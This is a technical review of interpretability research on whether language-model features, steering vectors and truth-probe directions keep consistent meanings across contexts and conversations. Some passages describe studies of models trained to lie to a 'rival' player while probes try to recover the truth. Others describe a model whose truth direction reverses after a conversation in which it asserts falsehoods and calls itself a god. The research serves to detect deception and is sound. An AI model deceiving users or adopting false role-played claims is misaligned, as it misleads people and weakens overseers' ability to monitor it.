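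One weakness is that the cosine compares raw logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the cosine but not the probabilities. If "noon" and "7" were the only tokens, the effects (−2, 0) and (0, 2) would change the probabilities identically but have a cosine of 0. Subtracting each effect's average over the vocabulary would solve this problem. It is unclear how much the problem matters in Gemma.

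### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected value-like features, which are tied to stored facts, to have similar effects wherever those facts are relevant. They did not expect this of pointer-like features, which support operations.

Hoang and colleagues selected value-like features with RAVEL, a set of prompts about cities. An automatic search looked for the smallest set of features that controls which country the model assigns to a city. Copying the values of these features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model answer "Japan" without changing what it says about the city's language or continent. The search chose 12,900 features in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. The ReLU set is a fifth of that SAE's dictionary, so many of those features may have little to do with countries. They then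 dropped features with fewer than eight usable texts.

For pointer-like features they used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt:

- In the copying task, a sequence of random words appears twice, and the model has to produce the word that followed it the first time.
- In the labelling task, the prompt assigns labels to groups of trigger words. "Produce" and "smell" together might mean "find".
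- The rule task uses invented categories, as in "Every storpist is a stopin".
- In the translation task, the prompt gives a few translated words and asks for another. Hoang and colleagues treat this task as a hybrid, since the answer also requires stored knowledge of vocabulary.

They kept the features that were active just before the answer in at least 90% of all examples, with a similar requirement across groups of prompts. This gave between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and SAE, and 239 in total, counting a feature once for each task in which it qualified. None was also in the value-like set for the same SAE.

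A feature can be active during a task without contributing to it, so Hoang and colleagues removed each selected set of features and measured accuracy on examples that the model had answered correctly. For comparison, they also removed equally large sets of other features that fired about as often and as strongly. The table gives the accuracy after removal, with the average for the comparison sets in brackets.

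| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
| Rules | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

The selected sets mattered more than the comparison sets in all twelve cases. Removing nine of the TopK SAE's 65,000 features was enough to ruin performance on the labelling task. These results are for whole sets, so some members may contribute nothing.

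### How rarely the effects agree

Very few features had the same effect everywhere:

| Features | Number tested | One shared direction | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

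Another 26 value-like features had effects along one line in opposite directions, or in a few bundles.

By the strictest test, which is whether there is a single shared direction, value-like features were no more consistent than pointer-like ones. About 0.2% of the value-like features passed, compared with 1.3% of the pointer-like cases. However, Hoang and colleagues found low-dimensional structure in 14% to 36% of the value-like features and almost none of the pointer-like cases.

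Part of that difference may be an artefact of how many texts each feature was tested in. The method accepts subspaces of up to eight dimensions, so a feature tested in only eight texts would count as low-dimensional even if its eight effects were all at right angles to one another. A pointer-like feature fires in nearly every example of its task, so it would normally reach the method's maximum of 64 texts, where unrelated effects could not count as low-dimensional. The selection also favours the expected result, because features that are active regardless of the answer are unlikely to promote the same answer each time.

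The threshold of 0.80 is also demanding, since a feature with a mean cosine of 0.7 would fail it despite having fairly similar effects. The counts therefore show that nearly identical effects are rare, but they are weaker evidence of how much a typical feature's effects differ. Two thirds of the pointer-like cases and 38% to 62% of the value-like features were undefined, so it would be wrong to count them as diffuse. All of these results come from one layer of one small model, on prompts with rigid templates.

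### Whether a constant rule explains the variation

The most important objection, which Hoang and colleagues raise themselves, is that a copying feature *should* change different logits each time, just as the word "I" refers to different speakers.

Suppose the vocabulary is "apple", "car" and "tree", and removing a copying feature subtracts 3 from the logit of the word to be copied. In three texts, one for each word, the effects are (−3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, −3), and the cosine between any two is 0. If we instead list the word to be copied first in each text, all three effects become (−3, 0, 0) and every cosine is 1. The method uses the same word order for every text, so a regular copying feature looks the same as a feature with no regularity.

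The ablation results give the objection some support. Removing the selected sets made the model lose the right answer across prompts with many different answers, as one would expect if the sets promote whichever answer is right. But accuracy would also fall if the removal disrupted the model's ability to recognize the task's format. One could test the rule for a single feature by measuring how much removing it lowers the correct answer's logit in each text. Removing a copying feature should lower that logit every time, and by more than it lowers the logits of other words in the prompt.

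The objection is weaker for value-like features, which by Hoang and colleagues' own reasoning should have had similar effects across contexts. Their explanation is that removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and "Spanish" in another, depending on the grammar. The description "promotes whatever France makes likely here" would cover both cases but is too vague to predict much.

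### Steering towards an intended answer

An older experiment measured effects relative to the intended answer. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues tested directions for traits such as short-sightedness about rewards. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, where each question had one answer that showed the trait and one that did not. To build a direction, they averaged the difference between the model's activations at the two answers over many questions. The trait's answer was "A" half the time and "B" half the time, so the average should not point towards one letter.

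They then added the direction to the stream at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times its length, and recorded the logit of the trait's answer minus the logit of the other answer. *Steerability* is the slope of the line that best fits these differences against strength. If the difference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. On another question, the differences might be 1, 0.5 and 0, giving a slope of −0.5. The average slope is then 0.5, which is positive even though steering had the opposite of the intended effect on the second question.

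If the rule "promotes the answer that shows the trait" held, the slope would be positive on every question, whichever letter that answer has. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, the slopes varied widely within every dataset and were sometimes negative. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. In some, much of the variation depended on whether the answer that shows the trait was labelled "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", and the preferred label differed between datasets. A description of such a direction would need to mention the layout of the question, which is unrelated to the trait.

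This is better evidence against a constant rule than the diffuse effects of copying features, but the directions themselves may be flawed. Each is an average over questions, which need not correspond to anything the model uses. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined this in Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 similar datasets. Steering was more reliable when the differences for individual questions pointed the same way as their average, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along that average direction. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. On that view, the labels for many of these directions were wrong from the start, not just in some contexts.

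Tan and colleagues also found some stability. They built steering directions with ordinary prompts, then used them with prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour being steered. Datasets that steered well with ordinary prompts tended to steer well with these prompts too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Steerability also correlated at 0.77 between the two models, which suggests that much of it depends on the behaviour and its dataset. The models are now old, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses the same measure. None of the test questions came late in a long conversation, where steering may work differently.

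### Input features and output features

Some features have little of the effect on the output that their descriptions suggest, whatever the context. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly detect patterns in the text, from *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Both definitions start from the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most.

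The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the best-ranked of the 20 tokens. If its rank is $r$, its probability is $p$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, then

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

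A score near 1 means that amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the tokens its direction points to.

Features sampled from Gemma-2-2B and 9B rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. A feature in layer 8 of the 2B model fires on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

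A few features scored high on both. One in layer 18 has "contact" as its top token, yet steering with it repeatedly produced "lenses". The rule "makes the model continue as if it had just read 'contact'" would cover this case and the one for "primary".

The two kinds of feature also tend to occur at different depths. Input scores were high and output scores close to zero in the first half of the network. The reverse was true in the last third, and both scores were low in between. The results of Hoang and colleagues may therefore not hold for later layers. They studied layer 12 of 26, where few features reliably promote the tokens that their own directions point to. Later features have fewer layers after them to redirect their effects, so a study of layer 22 might well find many more features with a single shared direction.

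Choosing features by output score improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues used this selection to raise the score of SAE steering to 0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and 0.47 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that is relative to the benchmark's published scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Their own runs without the selection scored 0.29 and 0.39, so the selection itself multiplied the score by about 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are often not the best ones for steering it.

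The output score comes from a single prompt, so it cannot show whether a feature has the same effect in other texts. Ronge and colleagues tried a few of their features in more than one setting. One has the published description "references to coffee" but fires on the token "coff". When they suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and wrote about a casket instead. Suppressing the feature for the word "exposure" reduced talk of protection in a text about chemical experiments and talk of exposure in one about photography. For both features, the simple rule for what activates the feature also predicted the effects of suppression. These are single examples that the researchers picked by hand.

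### Different strengths

Steering can also have different kinds of effects at different strengths, even on the same prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that researchers usually check a description by steering one feature at one typical strength, which is one cell of a larger grid. Their grid covers a range of positive and negative strengths, and compares steering a single feature with steering several features together and with steering along random directions.

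Their main example is a feature of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct labelled "AI self-disclaimer". The passages that activate it most typically begin with the model saying that it has no personal thoughts or emotions. They steered with it on questions such as "Are you sentient?", with 96 answers at each strength:

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
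| Answers an automatic check flags as broken | 10.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.1% |

Amplifying the feature to +500 removed the disclaimers, and the model instead spoke like a philosopher pondering the nature of thought. A feature that simply promoted disclaimers should not have removed them when amplified.

The voice did change, but much of the text was poor. The automatic check flags only very short answers and words or characters repeated many times in a row, so it misses recycled phrases. At +500, the vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Only 12 of the 96 answers passed a stricter test for repetition and variety, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

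In Gemma-2-2B-it, a cleaner case, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted a similar feature at a strength of 200. The share of answers in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%, while the variety of vocabulary was 98% of normal. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, so most answers had both the "we" voice and a disclaimer, although Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the voice as replacing the disclaimer.

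These experiments vary the strength but not the text, so they do not show that a feature means different things in different contexts. Their results resemble the finding that a neuron's weak and strong activations can go with different topics. The strengths may also be far above any activation the feature reaches on its own. The stream in Qwen has an average length of about 1,577, so adding 500 changes it by roughly a third. The feature that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ranked first for the philosophical style was, on average, only about 12 units more active in answers with that style than in answers to practical questions. If the feature's direction has roughly unit length, a strength of 500 is about forty times that difference. A label could be accurate over the feature's normal range and still fail at these strengths.

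It is also unclear how common such switches are. A screen of the 50 Qwen features most associated with the philosophical style found no further convincing case, but interventions strong enough to change the style also damaged the text. The screening rule even missed the disclaimer feature.

### Several features at once

The effect of removing a feature can depend on which others are still present. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three nearly perpendicular features of Qwen, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". A tomato soup recipe stayed intact when they suppressed any one of these at a strength of 500, but when they suppressed all three at that strength, the recipe often kept its layout and was filled with meaningless codes.

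A simple explanation would be that three changes add up to a bigger one. The sum of three perpendicular unit vectors has a length of √3, or about 1.73. The three feature directions overlap slightly, so their sum has a length of 1.91, and a joint strength of 500 moves the stream by about 955. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore compared the joint change with single and random directions at a strength of 1,000, which changed the stream's length and direction about as much. They also tried five other sets of three features that are active in answers to practical questions, also matched in size.

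| Change to the stream | Answers containing placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Suppressing the three features together | 7 of 72 |
| Suppressing only the philosophy feature | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Suppressing five other sets of three | 0 of 360 |

The size of the change alone does not explain the codes, since random directions and other features hardly ever produced them. The other sets still harmed the answers, and one broke more than half of them in other ways. It is less certain that the damage requires all three features together. The difference between 7 of 72 and 1 of 90 suggests that it does, but the confidence intervals overlap.

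The other models show the same contrast with random directions. In Gemma, amplifying three features together broke 58% of the answers to practical questions, compared with 2% for random directions of matched size. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, suppressing three features broke 21%, while random directions broke none. But suppressing a single Llama feature at matched size broke 12.5%, and the two results were too close to distinguish with 24 answers each. Of the three models, only Llama had an SAE trained on the same version that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered.

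If the joint effect is real, testing features one at a time can miss part of what they do. In Qwen, someone who suppressed only the philosophy feature at a strength of 500 would conclude that recipes do not depend on it. That would be true while the other two features are intact, but might not be if they were suppressed too. In ordinary use, the other features are active in some texts and inactive in others, so the effect of removing one feature could vary with the text.

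## How directions change their role during a conversation

Most of the experiments above compared separate, short texts. A conversation allows a stricter comparison, because researchers can ask a model the same question at the start and again many messages later. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, made this comparison using a direction that separated true answers from false ones at the start. By the end of some conversations, the false answers to certain questions scored higher along this direction than the true ones.

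### A direction for factual answers

Lampinen and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 3 27B. They assembled general yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and made "Yes" the correct answer to half of them. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream $h$ at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given.

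A linear classifier then learned a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that give factual answers a high score, $\varphi = w \cdot h + b$, and other answers a low one. The direction is a unit like any other, with "factual answer" as its description. To summarise how well it separates the answers to a set of questions, Lampinen and colleagues use a *margin*:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\varphi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \varphi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

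Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other one. Suppose a set has two questions, "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences) and "Do you have feelings?", and the factual answer to both is "No":

| Question and time | Score of "No" | Score of "Yes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualia, at the start | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Feelings, at the start | 2 | 0 | 2 |
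| Qualia, later | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Feelings, later | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 6 to −2, although the direction still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin therefore doesn't mean that the ranking reversed for every question. The margin also doesn't change when both answers shift by the same amount.

### Opposite day and two conversations

In the simplest test, the user tells the model that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions with reversed answers follow. The instruction alone greatly weakened the separation, and adding the sample questions reversed it. A direction for ethical answers also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

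Perhaps the direction had only ever tracked the answer the model is supposed to give, not the truth. The two normally coincide, because developers train chat models to answer truthfully. Lampinen and colleagues therefore fitted a new direction on general questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labelled by their real answers. A direction that tracks the expected answer would fail on this mixture, because the expected answer is true in the ordinary prompts but false in the opposite-day ones.

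They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the new direction's margin stayed roughly the same on general questions but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic. The same happened when they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, and the reversal appeared in nearly all layers from which a classifier could reliably read factuality.

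The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table gives the percentage that were correct.

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

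The fall from 86.4% to 36.4% is consistent with 19 and then 8 correct answers out of 22, so the question set may have been small. Scoring those questions also assumes that Gemma is not conscious. The chakras conversation avoids this problem because the answers to its questions are less disputable.

The direction could also change quickly. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. After the chakras conversation, a single extra exchange in which the model criticised its own answers partly reversed the change in the margin. Stories had much less effect than the conversations. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model named Gemma changed it somewhat more.

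The reversal was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3, and the directions changed little in the 4B version. This may be because smaller models are worse at using context, rather than because their directions are more stable.

The effect of steering could also reverse. A direction read at the answer token comes too late to influence the answer, so Lampinen and colleagues fitted another one at the token before it, to predict whether the right answer was "Yes". Adding this direction pushed the model towards "Yes" on the chakras questions when there was no earlier text, but towards "No" on the same questions after the chakras conversation. On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after. Steering effects already vary between single prompts, but here only the earlier conversation differed.

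### What the direction was tracking

The reversal may have occurred because the direction's meaning changed, from truth at the start of the conversation to something else later. Or the direction may always have tracked what the model would assert in its current role, in which case "factual answer" was the wrong description from the beginning. Nobody could tell these explanations apart at the start, because the model's role was then that of a truthful assistant.

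The topical questions reversed but the general ones did not. Both should have reversed if the direction had come to mean the opposite. Saying that its meaning changed only for chakras restates the result without explaining it. The role explanation predicts the pattern. A model playing a spiritual teacher still says that sound cannot cross a vacuum, two speakers in an argument assert different things, and someone telling a story does not assert its contents. Lampinen and colleagues also favour role-play as the explanation, rather than a change in what the model knows or believes.

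However, the refitted direction cannot simply track what the model asserts, because on opposite day the model asserts falsehoods and the classifier had to learn to disregard them. A better description might be "what the current role sincerely holds true". Someone playing opposite day still knows that the earth is smaller than the sun, whereas the spiritual teacher means what it says. Like the rule for "I", this rule would stay the same while its results changed with the speaker. If this description is right, the margin should stay positive when the model plays a swindler who sells chakra cures and knows that they are useless, which Lampinen and colleagues did not test.

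*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a controlled game to show how a wrong description of this kind can arise. The prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same with an ally and always opposite with a rival, so a classifier fitted only on ally trials could be tracking either.

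Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. A classifier fitted to the last layer on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random trial with bit 1 above a random trial with bit 0, so guessing gives 0.5. The classifier would score 0.994 if judged on the prescribed answer instead of the true bit. A second classifier, fitted on both kinds of trial, scored 1.000 for the true bit, so the last layer still contained that information. But this classifier was fitted on about twice as many examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt.

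Lampinen and colleagues' general questions leave a similar gap, because truth and what the role sincerely holds agree in all of the fitting data, even the opposite-day data. To separate them, one could add topical questions from late in the conversations, labelled with their true answers, and test the resulting direction on new topics and conversations. If it still separated true answers from false ones, the model would still represent truth, and the earlier direction would have been misdescribed. If no direction did, the conversation might have changed how the model represents those facts.

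Refitting a direction for each context can change the direction itself, so a different result would not show that the original direction's role had changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a classifier refitted for one prompt with a fixed classifier from a different prompt. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted classifier scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986. Lampinen and colleagues kept their direction fixed throughout each conversation, so refitting did not cause the reversals they found.

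Role-play does not always move such directions far. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters and measured how it represented claims that the character would have believed but that are now known to be false. For Darwin, one such claim was that the luminiferous aether transmits light. With a system prompt, the model took on the character's identity every time, but those claims stayed close to falsehoods the character would have rejected along a truth direction, shifting only slightly in favour of the character's beliefs.

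This counts against a general rule that truth directions track what the current role holds true. Sturgeon and colleagues put the claims in the user's message, so the character was not asserting them, but they report that moving the claims to the model's own turn made no significant difference. The directions may follow the role only after the model has argued for a claim, as it had in the chakras conversation.

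Context can also change a sentence's position along these directions when the model hasn't been given a role. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) applied three methods of finding such directions to four models and measured how a sentence's position changed after supporting, contradicting and irrelevant text. Relevant text affected the position, but irrelevant text also had a sizeable effect. Some of the movement in a long conversation may therefore be unrelated to the conversation's content.

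Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few conversations and concepts, and have not established how the changes happen. Asking the question might itself change the direction's role. Their steering test used a different direction, so it does not show that the model uses the direction that reversed.

### New relations between familiar words

In a conversation, the topic, the speaker's role and the claims made so far all change at once. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* ("in-context learning of representations"), isolated one kind of change. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk between neighbouring words and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting sequence, not the grid.

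For each word, Park and colleagues averaged the model's vectors over recent occurrences. After enough steps, the two main directions of variation in layer 26 reproduced the grid. They measured the fit with the *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

$$E = \sum_{\text{linked } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

The energy is the sum of the squared differences between linked words. If "apple" is linked to "car" and "car" to "bird", and each word has one number, the values 0, 3 and 1 give an energy of 9 + 4 = 13, while 0, 1 and 2 give 1 + 1 = 2. The energy would also be low if all the words had the same vector, but the plots show the words arranged in a grid, which rules that out. In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at predicting valid next steps.

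Park and colleagues also tested the days of the week, which Llama normally arranges in a ring by calendar order. They linked the days in a different order. The model learned to follow the new links, even though the old ring remained in the two main directions of variation and the new one appeared in the third and fourth. This is reassuring for a unit like K, because a direction that tracks the calendar order could keep its meaning while other directions carry the temporary order.

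Even the result with the grid of unrelated words may be explainable without any direction changing its meaning. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* attributes the result to two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier and predict it again. This works because a word that has followed "apple" once, such as "bird", is always a valid next step from "apple".

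Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut the probability that Llama gave valid steps from about 0.90 to 0.40, but did not disrupt the grid. Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut the probability to about 0.30 and disrupted the grid. When 32 random heads were switched off, the probability was about 0.85.

Each word in a walk comes after one of its neighbours, so its average vector comes to contain a mixture of its neighbours' vectors. When the researchers gave 16 words random vectors and added the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one, a grid appeared after doing this once. A feature for "the previous word was 'bird'" would have followed the same rule throughout the walk. This doesn't yet explain why the grid appears only after many steps of the walk, since the heads copy the previous word from the beginning.

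Models also make little use of the grid in later tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models struggled when they had to continue a walk from the user's message in their reply, even though the grid was as clear in their vectors as when they could continue the walk directly. They also struggled to infer a rule such as "go two steps down" from examples and apply it. On the four-by-four grid they were right about 40% of the time, whereas some models exceeded 75% when the prompt gave explicit coordinates. The rearranged vectors thus carry information about the grid that the models do not reliably use, which fits the distinction Baker and colleagues draw between information and use.

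### Why standard sparse autoencoders ignore word order

SAE features face the same problem as Lampinen and colleagues' direction. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that SAE training also assumes something false about sequences. The training loss is a sum over tokens, where $z_t$ is the list of feature activations at token $t$ and $R$ is the sparsity penalty:

$$\sum_t \Big( \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \Big)$$

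One can read such a loss as the negative logarithm of a probability, so adding penalties corresponds to multiplying probabilities:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_t e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

This is a product of identical factors, one per token, so shuffling the training tokens would leave the loss unchanged. It assumes that a feature's activity at one token gives no information about its activity at the next, and that the fifth token needs about as many features as the five-hundredth.

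Lubana and colleagues measured activations from two models on ordinary text. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily at later positions in the text. In artificial data whose statistics did not change along the sequence, that number stayed nearly constant. An activation's correlation with earlier ones also depended on its position. The preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in the current activation.

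These measurements contradict the assumptions in the loss but don't show that any feature changes its meaning. A feature for legal language that switches on in the first line of a contract and stays on would produce strong correlations even though it follows a single rule. The loss also allows such a feature, though it doesn't encourage it.

The more specific danger is that an SAE's limit on active features may be too low for late, information-rich tokens. Suppose an SAE can use only one feature per token and has features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). It will use the first for the activation (0.72, 0.69) and the second for (0.69, 0.72), although the two activations are almost identical. Lubana and colleagues prove a general version of this. A feature can therefore stop activating because another has replaced it, as also happens in absorption.

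### Sparse autoencoders that use word order

Lubana and colleagues' remedy, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that earlier tokens predict and a part that is new:

$$x_t = x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}$$

An attention layer computes the predictable part from the earlier activations. A standard SAE then describes the remainder, which is the only part that has to be sparse. The conference version, *Priors in time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2026), calls the method a Temporal SAE.

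On web text in Gemma-2-2B, the method explained 79% of the variance, as much as the best standard SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the rebuilt vector by length. Its similarity to the slowly changing part of the model's activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard SAEs. It grouped the tokens of a story by event and separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats. It also recovered Park and colleagues' grid more clearly than standard SAEs did. When Lubana and colleagues replaced the last word's representation with that of another word in the grid, the model's predictions changed as the grid implies for four of nine words. No other set of features they tried achieved this.

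The method's benefit for a catalogue of descriptions is less clear. The new part yields ordinary features with labels such as "university" and "slang". The predictable part, which holds most of the context, can have any number of active features, and Lubana and colleagues interpret it through its overall shape rather than feature by feature. The method also worked less well in a deep layer of Llama, where the new part accounted for most of the reconstruction.

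Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, use almost the same name for a simpler change. They keep the usual encoder and decoder but reserve 20% of the features for slowly changing content. An extra term in the loss asks these features to be more similar on adjacent tokens than on tokens from different texts. Its main part is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t,\, z_{t-1})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t,\, z^{(j)}_{t-1})}}$$

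where $z$ now holds only the reserved features, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and the sum runs over the previous tokens of all texts in the batch. With two texts, a similarity of 0.9 to the token's own neighbour and 0.1 to the other gives a loss of 0.37. If both similarities are 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Comparing with other texts prevents the features from satisfying the term by never changing at all.

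In Gemma-2-2B and the small model Pythia-160M, simple classifiers identified the subject of an exam question better from these features than from those of two other SAE designs. Reconstruction and the scores of the automatic descriptions were about as good. Steering with the reserved features also produced more coherent text at the same level of success.

The reserved features changed more smoothly, with an average largest jump between tokens of 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding features of a Matryoshka SAE in Gemma. But the training term directly encourages this smoothness, so the result is only weak evidence that the model's own concepts are smooth. Over all features, the average largest jump was 0.13, the same as for one of the standard designs.

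When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated passages, most of the strongest features switched at the boundaries, but some kept firing in the next passage. The researchers suggest that the model still held information about the earlier text. If so, when a feature keeps firing after a passage on biology, "biology came up earlier" could be an accurate description of it, but "biology" would be wrong about the current words. A scripted argument like Lampinen and colleagues' would test whether such features follow the topic, which stays the same, or the speaker's position, which changes with every message.

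## Tests of descriptions against how units behave

A description such as "biology" implies predictions about where a feature will fire, and researchers can compare these with the feature's actual activations. OpenAI built such a check into its 2023 method for describing neurons. After GPT-4 has written a description, a second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, reads only the description and a text, and guesses the neuron's activation at each token. The *simulation score* is the correlation between the guesses and the true values:

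$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_p}$$

Here $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$, $p_i$ is the guess, the bars mark averages, $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_p$ are standard deviations, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A score of 1 means the guesses rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations.

Most neurons fire rarely, so a random sample of texts may contain hardly any activations to predict. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give this as one reason why OpenAI also scored descriptions on a mixed sample of ten texts per neuron, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The scores were still low, averaging 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. Across the whole model, over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, which is fewer than one in a hundred.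 OpenAI takes a score this high to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's strongest activations.

OpenAI also devised a score based on the neuron's effect on the model. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's guesses and measures how far the next-token probabilities move from their normal values:

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{guesses}}}{D_{\text{average}}}$$

$D_{\text{guesses}}$ is the size of this shift, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is its size when the neuron's average activation replaces the true values. The score is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for guesses no better than a constant. OpenAI mostly used the correlation because this score takes a lot of compute.

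### An audit of high-scoring descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that it covers and wrote a sentence around each one. If the neuron did not fire on the word or phrase, the description's prediction was false. To find what the descriptions left out, the researchers searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron did fire and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. They removed ambiguous and incorrect test sentences.

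*Precision* is how often the neuron fires on strings that the description covers. *Recall* is how often the description covers strings that make the neuron fire. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, and the mean F1, which combines the two, was 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0. The descriptions therefore carried information about their neurons, but the neurons did not fire on about a third of the strings the descriptions covered.

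Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This can lower recall, because OpenAI's descriptions come from strong activations and may not fit weak ones. It can also raise precision, because even a tiny activation counts as a match. The neurons' failure to fire on a third of the texts that fit their descriptions is therefore more damaging to the descriptions than the recall result.

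All 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1. Among these top-scoring descriptions, the correlation between F1 and the simulation score was −0.1, so a higher score was no sign of a more accurate description. Correlations tend to be weak when one of the quantities varies so little, so the score may still be useful over its whole range.

### How a faulty description can score well

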